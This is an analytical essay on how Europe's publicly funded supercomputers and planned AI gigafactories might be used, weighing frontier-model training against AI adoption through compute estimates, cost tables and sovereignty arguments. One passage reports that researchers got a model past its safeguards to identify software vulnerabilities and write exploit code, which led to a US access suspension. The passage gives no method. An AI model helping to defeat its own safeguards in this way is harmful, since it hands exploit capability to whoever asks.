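# Should Europe's Public Compute Be Used to Train Frontier AI Models?

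## Europe's public compute and what frontier training requires

The European Union and its member states jointly fund a network of supercomputers, and since July 2026 they have been looking for companies to build much larger data centres for artificial intelligence. Europeans disagree about how to use these machines. Some want to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, so that Europe depends less on American and Chinese developers. Others would use the machines mainly for adoption, meaning the use of AI by firms, hospitals and public bodies, whoever made the model. Official plans promise both. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes a "critical deficit in large-scale computing infrastructure" at every stage of work with frontier models, from first training to everyday use.

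Those stages compete for the same chips, and they need the chips in different arrangements.

### Training, fine-tuning and inference

To train a model, a developer starts with random numbers as its parameters and adjusts them in small steps until the model predicts its training data well. For a frontier model, tens of thousands of chips share this work for months. They have to exchange results at every step before any can continue, so the slowest connection limits the speed of the whole run, and one broken chip can stop all the others until engineers restart the run from a saved copy. The developer therefore needs exclusive use of a single large block of chips on a very fast network until training ends.

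Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a task, such as summarising court files in Finnish. The procedure is similar to the original training but uses far less data, and a handful to a few hundred chips can finish the job in hours or days. Such jobs suit public supercomputers, where researchers normally submit work to a queue and wait for a slot.

Inference means running the model for its users. A single request needs little computing power, but requests arrive at all hours and can't sit in a queue for days, because users such as hospitals need prompt answers. The operator therefore needs chips that are always on, spare capacity for busy periods and plenty of fast memory, but can spread this hardware over many sites.

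So a public operator who sets aside a whole machine for one three-month training run turns everybody else away for three months.

### EuroHPC, the AI Factories and the Gigafactories

The EU and participating states fund and manage Europe's public supercomputers through a joint undertaking called EuroHPC. In 2024 the Commission began adding AI Factories, which are supercomputing centres that also offer data, training and technical help to start-ups, companies and researchers. EUbusiness reported at the launch that they were meant partly to help developers train large generative models. The first group had a budget of €1.5 billion, about half of it from EU programmes, and five of the sites were to get new supercomputers, according to Innovation News Network's *EuroHPC unveils €1.5bn funding for Europe's first AI factories*. There are now 19 AI Factories, and their most powerful machine, JUPITER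 in Germany, has the capacity of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to an estimate in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026). The H100 dates from 2022 and is the chip usually used to compare the capacity of AI data centres.

AI Gigafactories would be three to four times as large as that, led by industry with support from public money. When Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced them in February 2025, the plan was for four sites specialising in training very large models, each with around 100,000 of the latest chips (European Office of Cyprus, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*). An informal call that year drew 77 proposals from 16 member states. The purpose had widened by the time of the formal call. *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (ERA Portal Austria, 2026) lists inference and fine-tuning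 alongside training, and includes start-ups, small firms, universities and public authorities among the users.

The contract terms also reflect this widening, since they reserve a large share of the initial computing time for adoption. At the larger sites, 60% of the computing time that public bodies buy at first will go to platforms on which developers build and train models. The other 40% will go to ready-made AI services, which EuroHPC JU considers especially relevant to public administrations and small firms. At the medium-sized sites, the split is even. Later contracts can change these shares.

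### The July 2026 call

EuroHPC opened the call on 30 July 2026. It covers up to seven gigafactories, four medium and three large. Funding would include up to €10 billion of EU and national money and a hoped-for €20 billion or more from private investors.

Most of the public money has not been committed yet. For the opening phase, the EU has set aside €100 million for each medium site and €200 million for each large one, €1 billion in total, and participating states must at least match it. The remaining EU contribution, up to €4 billion, depends on the next EU budget, which starts after 2027. If the states contribute only the required minimum, about €2 billion of the €10 billion is committed so far. The Good Lobby (2026), a civil-society group, describes the whole €10 billion as committed, but the tender documents do not support this.

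The legal basis is Regulation 2026/150, which the EU adopted in January 2026 to extend EuroHPC's remit to gigafactories. Public bodies can either contribute directly to the cost of a site's computing equipment or promise to buy computing time of equivalent value once the site is running, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains. The call uses the second method. The EU's purchases may not exceed 17% of the equipment's cost. Payments run for five years and start only when the site passes a technical audit. Until then, the consortium pays the full cost of construction, which EuroHPC puts at €4–5 billion or more per site.

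The attraction for taxpayers is that they pay nothing for a site that never opens, but they also become customers of a private data centre. With exact matching by the states, public buyers would spend about a third of what the equipment costs. They would probably get less than a third of the machine, because the price of computing time must also cover electricity, staff and profit. The rest goes to commercial customers, possibly including the large American cloud companies. If a public authority wants the whole machine for a big training run, the operator has to provide a "single, undivided allocation" only on a best-efforts basis. For training a frontier model at a gigafactory, that clause is probably a bigger concern than the number of chips.

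Nobody can yet say how many bids there will be. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no offers. The lack of offers proves little by itself, because bidders for contracts of this size rarely file three weeks early. On 5 November, EuroHPC gave bidders for medium sites until 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) also told anyone with a draft or finished tender in the system to submit it afresh. At the end of the month, El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026), a report from the news agency Europa Press, cited sources saying that the deadline for large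 sites had moved again, to 30 December.

There are declared candidates, at least:

- Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton plan a joint site spread over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*.
- Spain is going for a large site, with a consortium that includes the government, Banco Santander and Telefónica.
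- Portugal has a bid in preparation at the port of Sines, with up to €200 million of public money for computing time, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026).
- The Czech broadcasting and data-centre company České Radiokomunikace also wants to compete, as Novinky.cz's *Čekání na AI gigafactory se protáhne. Brusel posunul termín* (2026) reports.

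The delays seem to be due more to money and paperwork than to a lack of interest, though the 77 expressions of interest required very little from those who submitted them.

### How large a training run could a gigafactory manage?

A medium gigafactory may open with the equivalent of 25,000 H100s and must later reach 75,000. A large one may open with the equivalent of 40,000 and reaches 100,000 only through an expansion that needs the next EU budget. Press reports still wrongly give 100,000 chips as the size of every site, as *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) did on the day of the launch.

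What those numbers mean for training is a matter of multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP, that the chips carry out. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 of them per second at the precision developers commonly use for training. In practice a large run achieves perhaps 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. So:

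100,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

The table applies the same formula to the other sizes. The chip counts and funding limits are those of EuroHPC JU.

| Machine | Capacity in H100s | Maximum EU contribution | 90-day run, whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | about 24,000 | not part of the call | 0.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Medium site, opening | 25,000 | €100 million | 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
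| Medium site, expanded | 75,000 | €500 million in total | 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Large site, opening | 40,000 | €200 million | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Large site, expanded | 100,000 | €1 billion in total | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

The call counts capacity in H100-equivalents, so a consortium could meet the 100,000 minimum with about 40,000 chips from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which perform around 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second each. The 90-day total would stay at 3 × 10^26 FLOP. With 100,000 Blackwell chips, it would rise to nearly 8 × 10^26 FLOP.

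Consortia may build more than the minimum, but without extra EU money. Judging by the power requirements, some might. EuroHPC estimates that 40,000 H100-equivalents need 20 to 50 megawatts, yet it wants an expanded large site to support at least 150 megawatts. At the same ratio, that would power between 120,000 and 300,000 H100-equivalents. With 300,000, a 90-day training run could use about 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

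Leading developers seldom publish how much compute they use for training, so any comparison rests on outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, estimated that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A large gigafactory with the minimum 100,000 H100-equivalents would need almost five months to match that, or a full year in its opening phase. No gigafactory will be running before 2028, more than two years after Grok 4's release.

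In July, EuroHPC JU (2026) expected to choose the winners in early 2027 and operations to begin within 18 months. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target. Medium sites are now more likely to open in late 2028 because of their new deadline. Expansion may take up to another year after the new money arrives, so sites probably won't reach full size before 2029. If the largest training runs only double in size each year, which would be slow by the standards of the past decade, the mid-2025 figure will grow to 4 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2028, about thirteen times what the minimum large site could do in 90 days.

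A lab also needs compute for more than the final training run. Before that run, researchers train many smaller models to find out which data and designs work, and most of these experiments yield no improvement. Afterwards, the developer uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts huge numbers of tasks, such as programming problems, and the developer adjusts its parameters towards the attempts that succeeded. This stage uses inference as well as training capacity because the model has to write out every attempt. Serving users then requires chips for as long as the model is in service. A lab whose only compute was one gigafactory would have to fit all this around its final run or make that run smaller.

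American developers can draw on far more compute. Stargate, the data-centre venture of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, aims for 10 gigawatts, and four big American technology companies together plan roughly $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to The Good Lobby. All seven gigafactories at their minimum full size would total 0.93 gigawatts. Stan reported that they would more than double the EU's AI compute. If each site had the report's minimum of 100,000 chips, the EU's present total would be equivalent to fewer than 700,000 chips.

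More efficient methods could make up part of the difference, since developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. But Europe's competitors find them too, and have more chips to use them on.

### The two projects aimed at frontier models

Two public efforts do target the frontier directly, and neither is waiting for the gigafactories.

In February 2026 the Commission and EuroHPC launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to select a single project. Under the terms in the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the winner is to build an open model equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters, which should outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks. The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year. In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, which is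 to build an open-source model fluent in all 24 official EU languages. The model had no release date at that point, according to Dutch IT Channel's *EUROPA-consortium wint AI-miljoenenproject*.

If EuroHPC's machines add up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a generous assumption at more than four times JUPITER's capacity, the winner's 2.5% share is 2,500 of them for a year. That is enough for about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a sixteenth of the Grok 4 estimate. The Commission encourages a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a fraction of the parameters are used for any given piece of text. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token (a word or part of one). A model with 40 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would therefore need 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of the allowance. So EUROPA can very likely produce a model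 of the size the competition requires, but that won't necessarily make it a frontier model, because parameter count doesn't measure quality.

In its announcement, the Commission refers to a "strategic gap in high-end AI" but does not measure it in months or test scores. The shortfall in compute is therefore easier to state than the gap between Europe's best current models and the leading ones. But compute is a poor substitute for that comparison, because a developer with good data and a clever design can do better than its chips would suggest.

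On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, according to the French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). It will pool public computing capacity and private investment in a non-profit research laboratory, the European Future AI Lab. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding is more than €1 billion and that operations will start in the second quarter of 2027.

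The only figure for the lab's compute, 100 million chip-hours a year, comes from Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news article that no human checked before publication. If the figure is right, the lab will have the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running continuously. At H100 speed and 40% utilisation, a training run of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP would use the whole year's allowance and leave nothing for experiments.

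The lab's founders seem to have decided to look for a different route instead of repeating the leaders' training runs with fewer chips. Le Fil IA describes the lab's subject as new kinds of AI architecture, such as models of the physical world. This research can start on a modest machine, but if it succeeds, somebody has to build the result at full size. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, made this point about plans for a public-private frontier lab, which it said would need money to scale up its breakthroughs as well as to make them. It cited an older Epoch AI forecast that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets would be able to train frontier models. Private pledges to the new lab come to €160 million a year.

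## The case for building a European frontier model

People who want Europe to train frontier models and people who would put adoption first can both cite Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. His September 2024 report to the European Commission, *The future of European competitiveness*, examined why Europe's economy was falling behind America's. It recommended that EuroHPC set aside much more computing power for training AI models and developing algorithms, and add cloud and storage so that developers could train at several sites. It separately recommended that companies in sectors such as cars, energy, robotics and pharmaceuticals share data and work with researchers and AI developers on applications for their own industries.

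Extra training capacity need not go into a frontier model, since start-ups could use a good deal of it for small models and fine-tuning. To get from Draghi's recommendations to a European rival to the best American and Chinese models, one has to accept four further claims:

- Frontier capability will decide how much economic and political strength a country has.
- Foreign companies or governments can withdraw access to their models.
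- Europe can build a competitive model at a price it can pay.
- Public compute is the right means of doing it.

### Frontier capability and economic strength

The best-known advocate of building a European frontier model is Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, the Paris company behind Europe's leading models. In "Build or surrender", an essay published on LinkedIn on 15 October 2026, he called leaving frontier models to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake". *Mistral-Chef* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises his argument that Europe built applications for the internet but left the platforms to others, and that its companies now pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year. Mensch expects dependence on foreign AI to be worse, because nobody owns the internet's basic protocols, whereas the owner of a model can raise its price, forbid certain uses or withdraw a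 version.

Jarek Kutylowski, who heads the German translation company DeepL, agrees. He gives the example of software engineering, where companies now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of salaries. Without European models, he told Politico, that money goes to the United States (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*).

Both men have a commercial interest in this. Investors valued Mistral at €21 billion in September, and the company wants to raise more capital and increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year. DeepL sells AI translation. But Cornelißen points out that the opposing camp includes companies whose business depends on models they buy from others, such as the Swedish legal software firm Legora.

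The €260 billion is weaker evidence than Mensch suggests, because European companies may well gain more from the software than they pay for it. The figure is better evidence of how hard it is to leave a platform once a business has built on it.

How much frontier models matter also depends on whether AI models become interchangeable. *造，还是投降？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, divides the market in two. For everyday work such as emails, customer service and contract translation, many models are good enough and buyers choose on price. For cyber defence, scientific research and critical infrastructure, the best model gives its users an advantage, and governments have reasons to restrict it. This division seems about right. Even Legora's founder, Max Junestrand, who considers a competitive European lab wishful thinking, concedes that getting the newest models later than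 American firms is a disadvantage.

None of this yet requires Europe to own a frontier model. A cyber-defence agency can get the same benefit from a rented model as long as the owner and the owner's government allow it.

### The June 2026 suspension

In June 2026 the American government stopped foreigners from using two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the American developer Anthropic had released on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

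On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence for any export or transfer of the two models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Even Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

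On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

Researchers at Amazon had set off the episode by finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of this, but Commerce withdrew the order after the company trained a better filter.

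The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet applied the order to all foreigners. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user never receives the model itself. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The weak legal basis gave foreign customers little protection, because the order took effect at once and the lawsuit that the law review cites came eleven days later.

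So the American government can withdraw a frontier model from European users within hours, for reasons that have nothing to do with Europe. But the episode was milder than some accounts suggest, such as 虎嗅网's description of European banks, hospitals and government departments suddenly losing their best tools. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few of these institutions can have come to rely on it, and customers could still use Anthropic's previous best model.

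The order in which users regained access is more worrying for Europe, because American institutions came first while foreign governments and companies waited with no date set. On the same day, OpenAI released its newest model only to a short list of partners approved by the US government. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. Similar delays of a few weeks now look quite likely at each release. There is much less evidence for a long cut-off aimed at Europe that also covers older models, which is the danger that would best justify spending tens of billions. Access guaranteed by contract or treaty would be a cheaper protection, if Washington honoured it.

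### "CERN for AI" and its price

Mensch thinks Europe already has the technology and the talent. He told EU leaders at their informal summit on 13 November that it needs speed, money and coordination, according to 观察者网's *中美搁那争呢，咱欧洲也得入局* (2026), a Chinese news report. Others have tried to estimate how much money it needs, often in proposals for a "CERN for AI".

The name "CERN for AI" comes from the physics laboratory near Geneva, where European states share machines that none of them would build alone. It has been used for a worldwide research institute, a shared machine, a funding body and a set of commercial data centres. In 2017 the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed an international laboratory for AI in the public interest. In 2023 LAION, a German non-profit, petitioned for a public supercomputer on which researchers would build open models. In 2024 von der Leyen promised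 a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does, and in 2025 she also compared the gigafactories to CERN.

*CERN for AI*, which Juijn, Pataki and colleagues wrote in 2024 for the Centre for Future Generations, gives a far more detailed design. It proposes a European institution with one main research centre and 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two Blackwell chips. The chips would be housed on at most five campuses, to keep them close enough together for large training runs. The budget is €30–35 billion over three years. Earlier proposals ranged from €25 billion to €110 billion.

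| Item | Cost over three years | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Superchips | €13 billion | 200,000 at about €65,000 each |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | €14 million per megawatt, 470 megawatts |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion | 28% on top of the chip price within racks, 15% between racks |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
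| Other operations | €1 billion | maintenance and governance |
| Total | €31.5 billion | |

The assumed energy price is low for Europe, but doubling it would hardly change the total. Under the stated assumptions, three years of electricity would cost about €0.9 billion, so the table already includes some margin.

This is a much bigger machine than anything the EU is now buying. It has the computing power of about a million H100s, compared with a combined 600,000 for all seven gigafactories at their minimum full size. If every campus worked on one model, a 90-day run could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times as much as a run at a large gigafactory of the minimum full size and close to the cautious projection of 4 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest runs of mid-2028.

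A single campus with 40,000 superchips would provide about 6 × 10^26 FLOP for training. Juijn and colleagues thought this would match the models American developers were then building. They were roughly right, since Grok 4, released in 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. By mid-2028, though, one campus would provide only a sixth of the compute needed.

The Centre for Future Generations itself estimates that the cost of developing frontier models grows 3.5 times a year. At that rate, if one model costs €1 billion in 2027, its successors would cost €3.5 billion in 2028, €12 billion in 2029 and €43 billion in 2030, which is more than the institution's whole three-year budget. That growth will probably slow, because few investors could fund it. Even so, the budget includes no money for replacing the chips, so it pays for roughly one generation of competitive hardware.

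In a comment posted on the blog Silicon Continent before the June suspension, one of the co-authors says they have "moved away" from a publicly funded effort to compete directly at the frontier. The co-author distrusts strategies that rely on open models and still wants Europe to build more compute.

VUB's *Sovereignty is not European chatbot* (2026), an opinion piece from a Brussels university, calls a competitive European model "simply impossible", mainly because the best models help their developers improve them faster. China gives reason to doubt that, because its developers built models good enough to sell in Europe even though American export controls kept the best chips from them. According to a commentary on 虎嗅网, the German search engine Ecosia halved its costs by replacing Mistral's models with Chinese ones on European servers. But the same commentary adds that Europe can't combine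 the advantages China had, which were a huge single market, plenty of engineers, patient investors and a coordinated industrial policy.

Mistral's record shows what a smaller budget can achieve. It used 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips for Mistral Large 3, which entered a popular ranking in sixth place among open models, according to *Mistral unveils next generation models for NVIDIA platforms*. Its successor, Mistral Large 4, has a trillion parameters and came out on 6 October 2026. Saillofest (2026), in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, says the new model puts France third in the world, behind the United States and China, but finds the publicity more spectacular than the technology. France could also still be far behind the country in second place.

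Whether a second-best European model would be good enough depends on what it is for. Juijn and colleagues describe a market in which the winner takes most of the sales and a slightly inferior model may find almost no users. On that view, Europe should build a model only if it can match the leaders. 虎嗅网 makes the opposite case by comparing AI with satellite navigation. Europe built Galileo although the American GPS was free, because the American military controlled GPS and until 2000 deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. Galileo was late and over budget, and in 2019 it failed for several days, but Europe can now refuse terms it doesn't like. A second-best European model could serve the same purpose even if few people used it.

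One weakness of the comparison is that a navigation satellite stays useful for many years, while a model trained in 2028 would be out of date by 2030. Europe would have to keep paying for new versions of its backup, and each version would have to be better than the older American models and the open-weight ones that Europeans could still use during a cut-off.

### Is public compute the right means?

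Governments could support a European frontier model without training it on public compute, by investing in a company such as Mistral or promising to buy from it.

The argument for a public institution is strongest for research that companies won't fund. Juijn and colleagues make trustworthy AI the mission of their proposed CERN for AI, since nobody yet knows how to make frontier models safe and reliable. They advise Europe to pursue neglected approaches rather than try to beat American companies at current methods. The institution would run three to ten research programmes on such approaches, which could include building systems with a mathematical proof that they stay within set limits. It could also train large models, partly for the income and the experience.

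These aims compete for the same chips. If ten programmes shared the hardware equally, each would have the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, as much as one large gigafactory. To train a frontier model, the director would have to stop most of the other research for months. The design is therefore better suited to inventing new methods than to giving Europe an up-to-date model every year.

The Commission's existing programmes are not a CERN in this sense. They have no common research mission and no central staff, and private consortia would own the gigafactories and sell time on them. In 2024, Juijn and colleagues criticised the EU for spreading its AI money over too many countries. One of their examples was a project in which 16 member states were to develop language models with less than €100 million between them. Kostanic (2026) reports that Europe now has 35 national language models, none of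 them competitive. The new European Future AI Lab is closer to a CERN, but its initial funding is about a thirtieth of the proposed budget.

The54, a group of entrepreneurs and scientists from every EU country, calls mainly for more public money. Its open letter to EU leaders, *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), asks for a dedicated AI allocation in the 2028–2034 budget and for elite research institutes with access to world-class compute. The 59 signatories include Kutylowski, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the economist Philippe Aghion. They name no sum, and their chapters on investment and research don't propose a public training run. They credit the EU with "tens of billions of euros" for gigafactories, but the public share is at most €10 billion, most of it uncommitted.

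The signatories also want public bodies to spend their existing IT budgets on European AI providers. Cornelißen thinks public procurement is the strongest lever, because tenders and contracts determine whether European models get customers. Redirecting existing budgets would cost far less than building a new laboratory. But if the European models are worse than the alternatives, hospitals and ministries would end up with worse tools.

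Private investors are already paying for some of the hardware. Mistral borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to install 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips near Paris, according to IntuitionLabs' *Mistral Large 3*. Those chips are equivalent to roughly 35,000 H100s, not far below the 40,000 with which a large gigafactory may open. One reader of Silicon Continent feared that a government-funded competitor would hurt Mistral and then collapse. That risk is real if both train the same sort of model and recruit the same few hundred specialists, but it is smaller if the public institution sticks to research and leaves products to companies.

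### How sovereign would the model be?

AI sovereignty is the ability to keep using, inspecting and changing the AI one depends on without anyone else's permission. A model provides only part of that ability, as the table shows for a European open-weight model trained on Nvidia chips.

| Layer | Europe's dependence today | What the European model would change |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia supplies most AI chips | Nothing: new chips still depend on American export policy |
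| Software | Developers rely on Nvidia's CUDA programming tools | Little, unless developers adapt their code to other chips |
| Cloud | American companies dominate the market | Users could run the model in a European data centre |
| Model | The best models are American, and many of the best open ones are Chinese | Users could keep, inspect and alter it |
| Data | Many users send their data to foreign providers | Sensitive data could stay on the user's own machines |

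The gains in the lower three rows depend on the weights being open. A closed Mistral model would still be subject to European law, which matters when an authority demands access to data. But Cornelißen writes that, for a company in Cologne, a model from Paris belongs to someone else just as much as one from San Francisco. Mistral presented Large 4 as an open-weight model and promised the weights by the end of October, but had not published them or a licence by 26 October.

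Locating data centres in Europe doesn't guarantee much independence either. *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's dependence on foreign AI, recommends building many more data centres, mainly for running models. *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry* objects that these would be American infrastructure in Europe, running American models and cloud software on American chips. Draghi had already judged it too late to challenge the big American cloud companies across the whole market, and wanted European alternatives for sensitive uses.

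Chips are the hardest dependence to remove. Nvidia says Mistral trained its whole Mistral 3 family on Nvidia hardware, and the Centre for Future Generations design also relies on Nvidia. The US government has shown it is willing to ration chips as well as models. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule capping chip exports to many countries, including some EU members such as Poland. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. Europe has one strong source of leverage, the Dutch company ASML, whose machines chipmakers need to make the most advanced chips. In the *Europe 2031* scenario, as Kaltheuner recounts it, Europe eventually loses even this.

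Still, losing access to new chips would hurt Europe more slowly than losing access to a model. In June, Fable 5 stopped working for everyone on the day of the order. If Washington stopped chip exports, a European model would keep running on the chips already installed, and engineers could keep adapting it. But Europe would lose the ability to train much larger successors. If rivals doubled the size of their training runs each year, those runs would be eight times as large after three years. By then, many of the European chips would also be nearing the end of their useful lives.

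## The case for putting adoption first

People who would put adoption first tend to give three reasons: most of the value of AI goes to those who use it, Europe has too few frontier labs to keep frontier-scale data centres busy, and Europe can secure access to foreign models for less than it would cost to build a rival. Each could be true without the others. A shortage of European labs, for example, makes it doubtful that anyone will fill the gigafactories, but it doesn't affect whether the US government will let Europeans use American models.

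### Who gets the value?

Von der Leyen sided with adoption in her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026. She told the European Parliament that Europeans "do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to draw "the greatest value from it". Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*, call this a major shift from her 2025 speech, in which she called European AI "essential to Europe's future independence". At the EU summit in Dublin on 13 November, she said that Europe could gain a lot from AI by using data from its strong manufacturing industry, according to B.T.'s *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem* (2026).

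Legora's Max Junestrand similarly thinks public and private money should go into working out how to create value with the technology instead of catching up with its leaders, 观察者网 reports.

The economic argument for putting adoption first comes from an essay on the blog Silicon Continent, which expects frontier models to become a commodity. If several labs sell similar models, customers can switch between them, so each lab has to keep its prices low and spend what it earns on the next model. The profits go to businesses that are harder to replace. One reader of the essay compares the industry to a barbell, with chipmakers at one end, firms that fit AI into people's work at the other, and the labs squeezed in between. The CT scanner is a well-known precedent. The British company EMI introduced it in the early 1970s but had left the business by about 1980, while General Electric, with its hospital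 sales network, profited from it.

Suppose an insurer saves €300,000 a year by having a model read claims, and the lab that provides the model spends €50,000 a year running it. If three labs offer interchangeable models, the price will fall towards €50,000 and the insurer will keep most of the gain. If only one lab offers such a model, the price could rise to nearly €300,000. So users get most of the value only as long as the labs compete, and Europe can't do much to keep them competing by adopting AI faster.

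Another of the blog's readers gives two reasons to expect low prices. Most customers will settle for older, cheaper models, as they do with phones, and three or more competitors will struggle to keep prices high without an explicit agreement. But the same reader expects the labs' spending war to end eventually. If it ends because some labs run out of money, the survivors will be able to charge more.

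Mensch said in an October interview that if Europe only builds applications on foreign models, it will get what others leave over and run a serious trade deficit. A trade deficit in AI isn't a loss in itself, since the insurer in the example is better off even if every euro of the model's price goes to California. But Europe would miss out on the tax revenue and on the engineers who learn by building models. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface told Soares and Jahangir that Europe doesn't need to win the race for scale, but it needs enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep its lead in applications. That is a good reason to train some models in Europe, though they need not be frontier models.

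The value argument also weakens the case for more public compute to support adoption. The barbell view holds that companies gain little from AI mainly because they haven't reorganised their work around what models can already do. More chips wouldn't help a hospital whose records are in six incompatible systems, for example.

### The Snabe blueprint

The EU's most detailed official plan for adoption still calls for a great deal of compute. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, presented it to von der Leyen on 30 November 2026, months earlier than planned because AI was advancing so quickly. His appointment had led to a dispute over conflicts of interest, since he has held top posts at Siemens and SAP, which both sell software to industry.

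According to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026), the blueprint lists six priority sectors: health, transport, agri-food, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. It proposes ten initiatives, each with a goal for 2030 and steps for the next 12 months. One would raise Europe's computing capacity to 15% of the world total, and others concern advanced semiconductors, preventive healthcare and precision farming. Snabe also wants simpler rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted finance. The Commission has so far promised only to review the recommendations.

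The 15% target is far more ambitious than the gigafactory programme. If the $725 billion that four American companies plan to spend this year paid for all the new capacity outside Europe, Europe would have to spend about $128 billion a year to install 15% of the world's new capacity. It would have to spend more to reach a 15% share of all capacity if its present share is lower. The gigafactories are supposed to attract about €30 billion in total. If American data centres in Europe count towards the target, Europe could get near 15% without owning much of that capacity.

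### Can Europe fill its gigafactories?

A data centre loses money when its chips stand idle. *Built for Purpose* (Hess and Sieker, 2025) therefore examines who would use the gigafactories, starting with the labs. By October 2025, developers had trained 36 models with more than 10^25 FLOP each, an amount that a full-size large gigafactory could supply in about three days. American labs had trained 28 of these models, and the only two from Europe were Mistral's.

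Hess and Sieker then mapped the existing and planned clusters with more than 30,000 chips in the United States and Europe, and sorted them by how their operators keep them in use. Many of the planned clusters had only been announced, and the size of many sites was unknown.

| How the operator fills the cluster | Examples from the map | European candidates |
|---|---|---|
| A lab builds it for its own use | xAI in Memphis, Google in Nebraska and Ohio | None in 2025 |
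| A lab commits in advance to most of the capacity | OpenAI in Texas, Anthropic in Indiana, Mistral near Paris | Mistral |
| Many customers rent what they need | Nebius in Finland, Sesterce's planned French sites | Companies, start-ups, universities |

From this, Hess and Sieker derived two scenarios. A gigafactory could find one or a few very large customers, which would fit the original purpose of training frontier models, or it could combine the demand of many smaller ones. They prefer the second because Mistral is the only European lab that could fill such a site, and it already has its own compute arrangements. Mistral has since borrowed money for its own cluster near Paris. The new European Future AI Lab would be a more obvious tenant, but it would probably fill only about a tenth of a large site at full size.

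A very large customer need not be European. OpenAI has agreed to use a planned site in Norway with 100,000 chips, and its partner there, Nscale, belongs to the Nordic-Baltic consortium that is bidding for a gigafactory. An American lab could fill a European gigafactory, which would give the operator the customer it needs but leave Europe as dependent as before.

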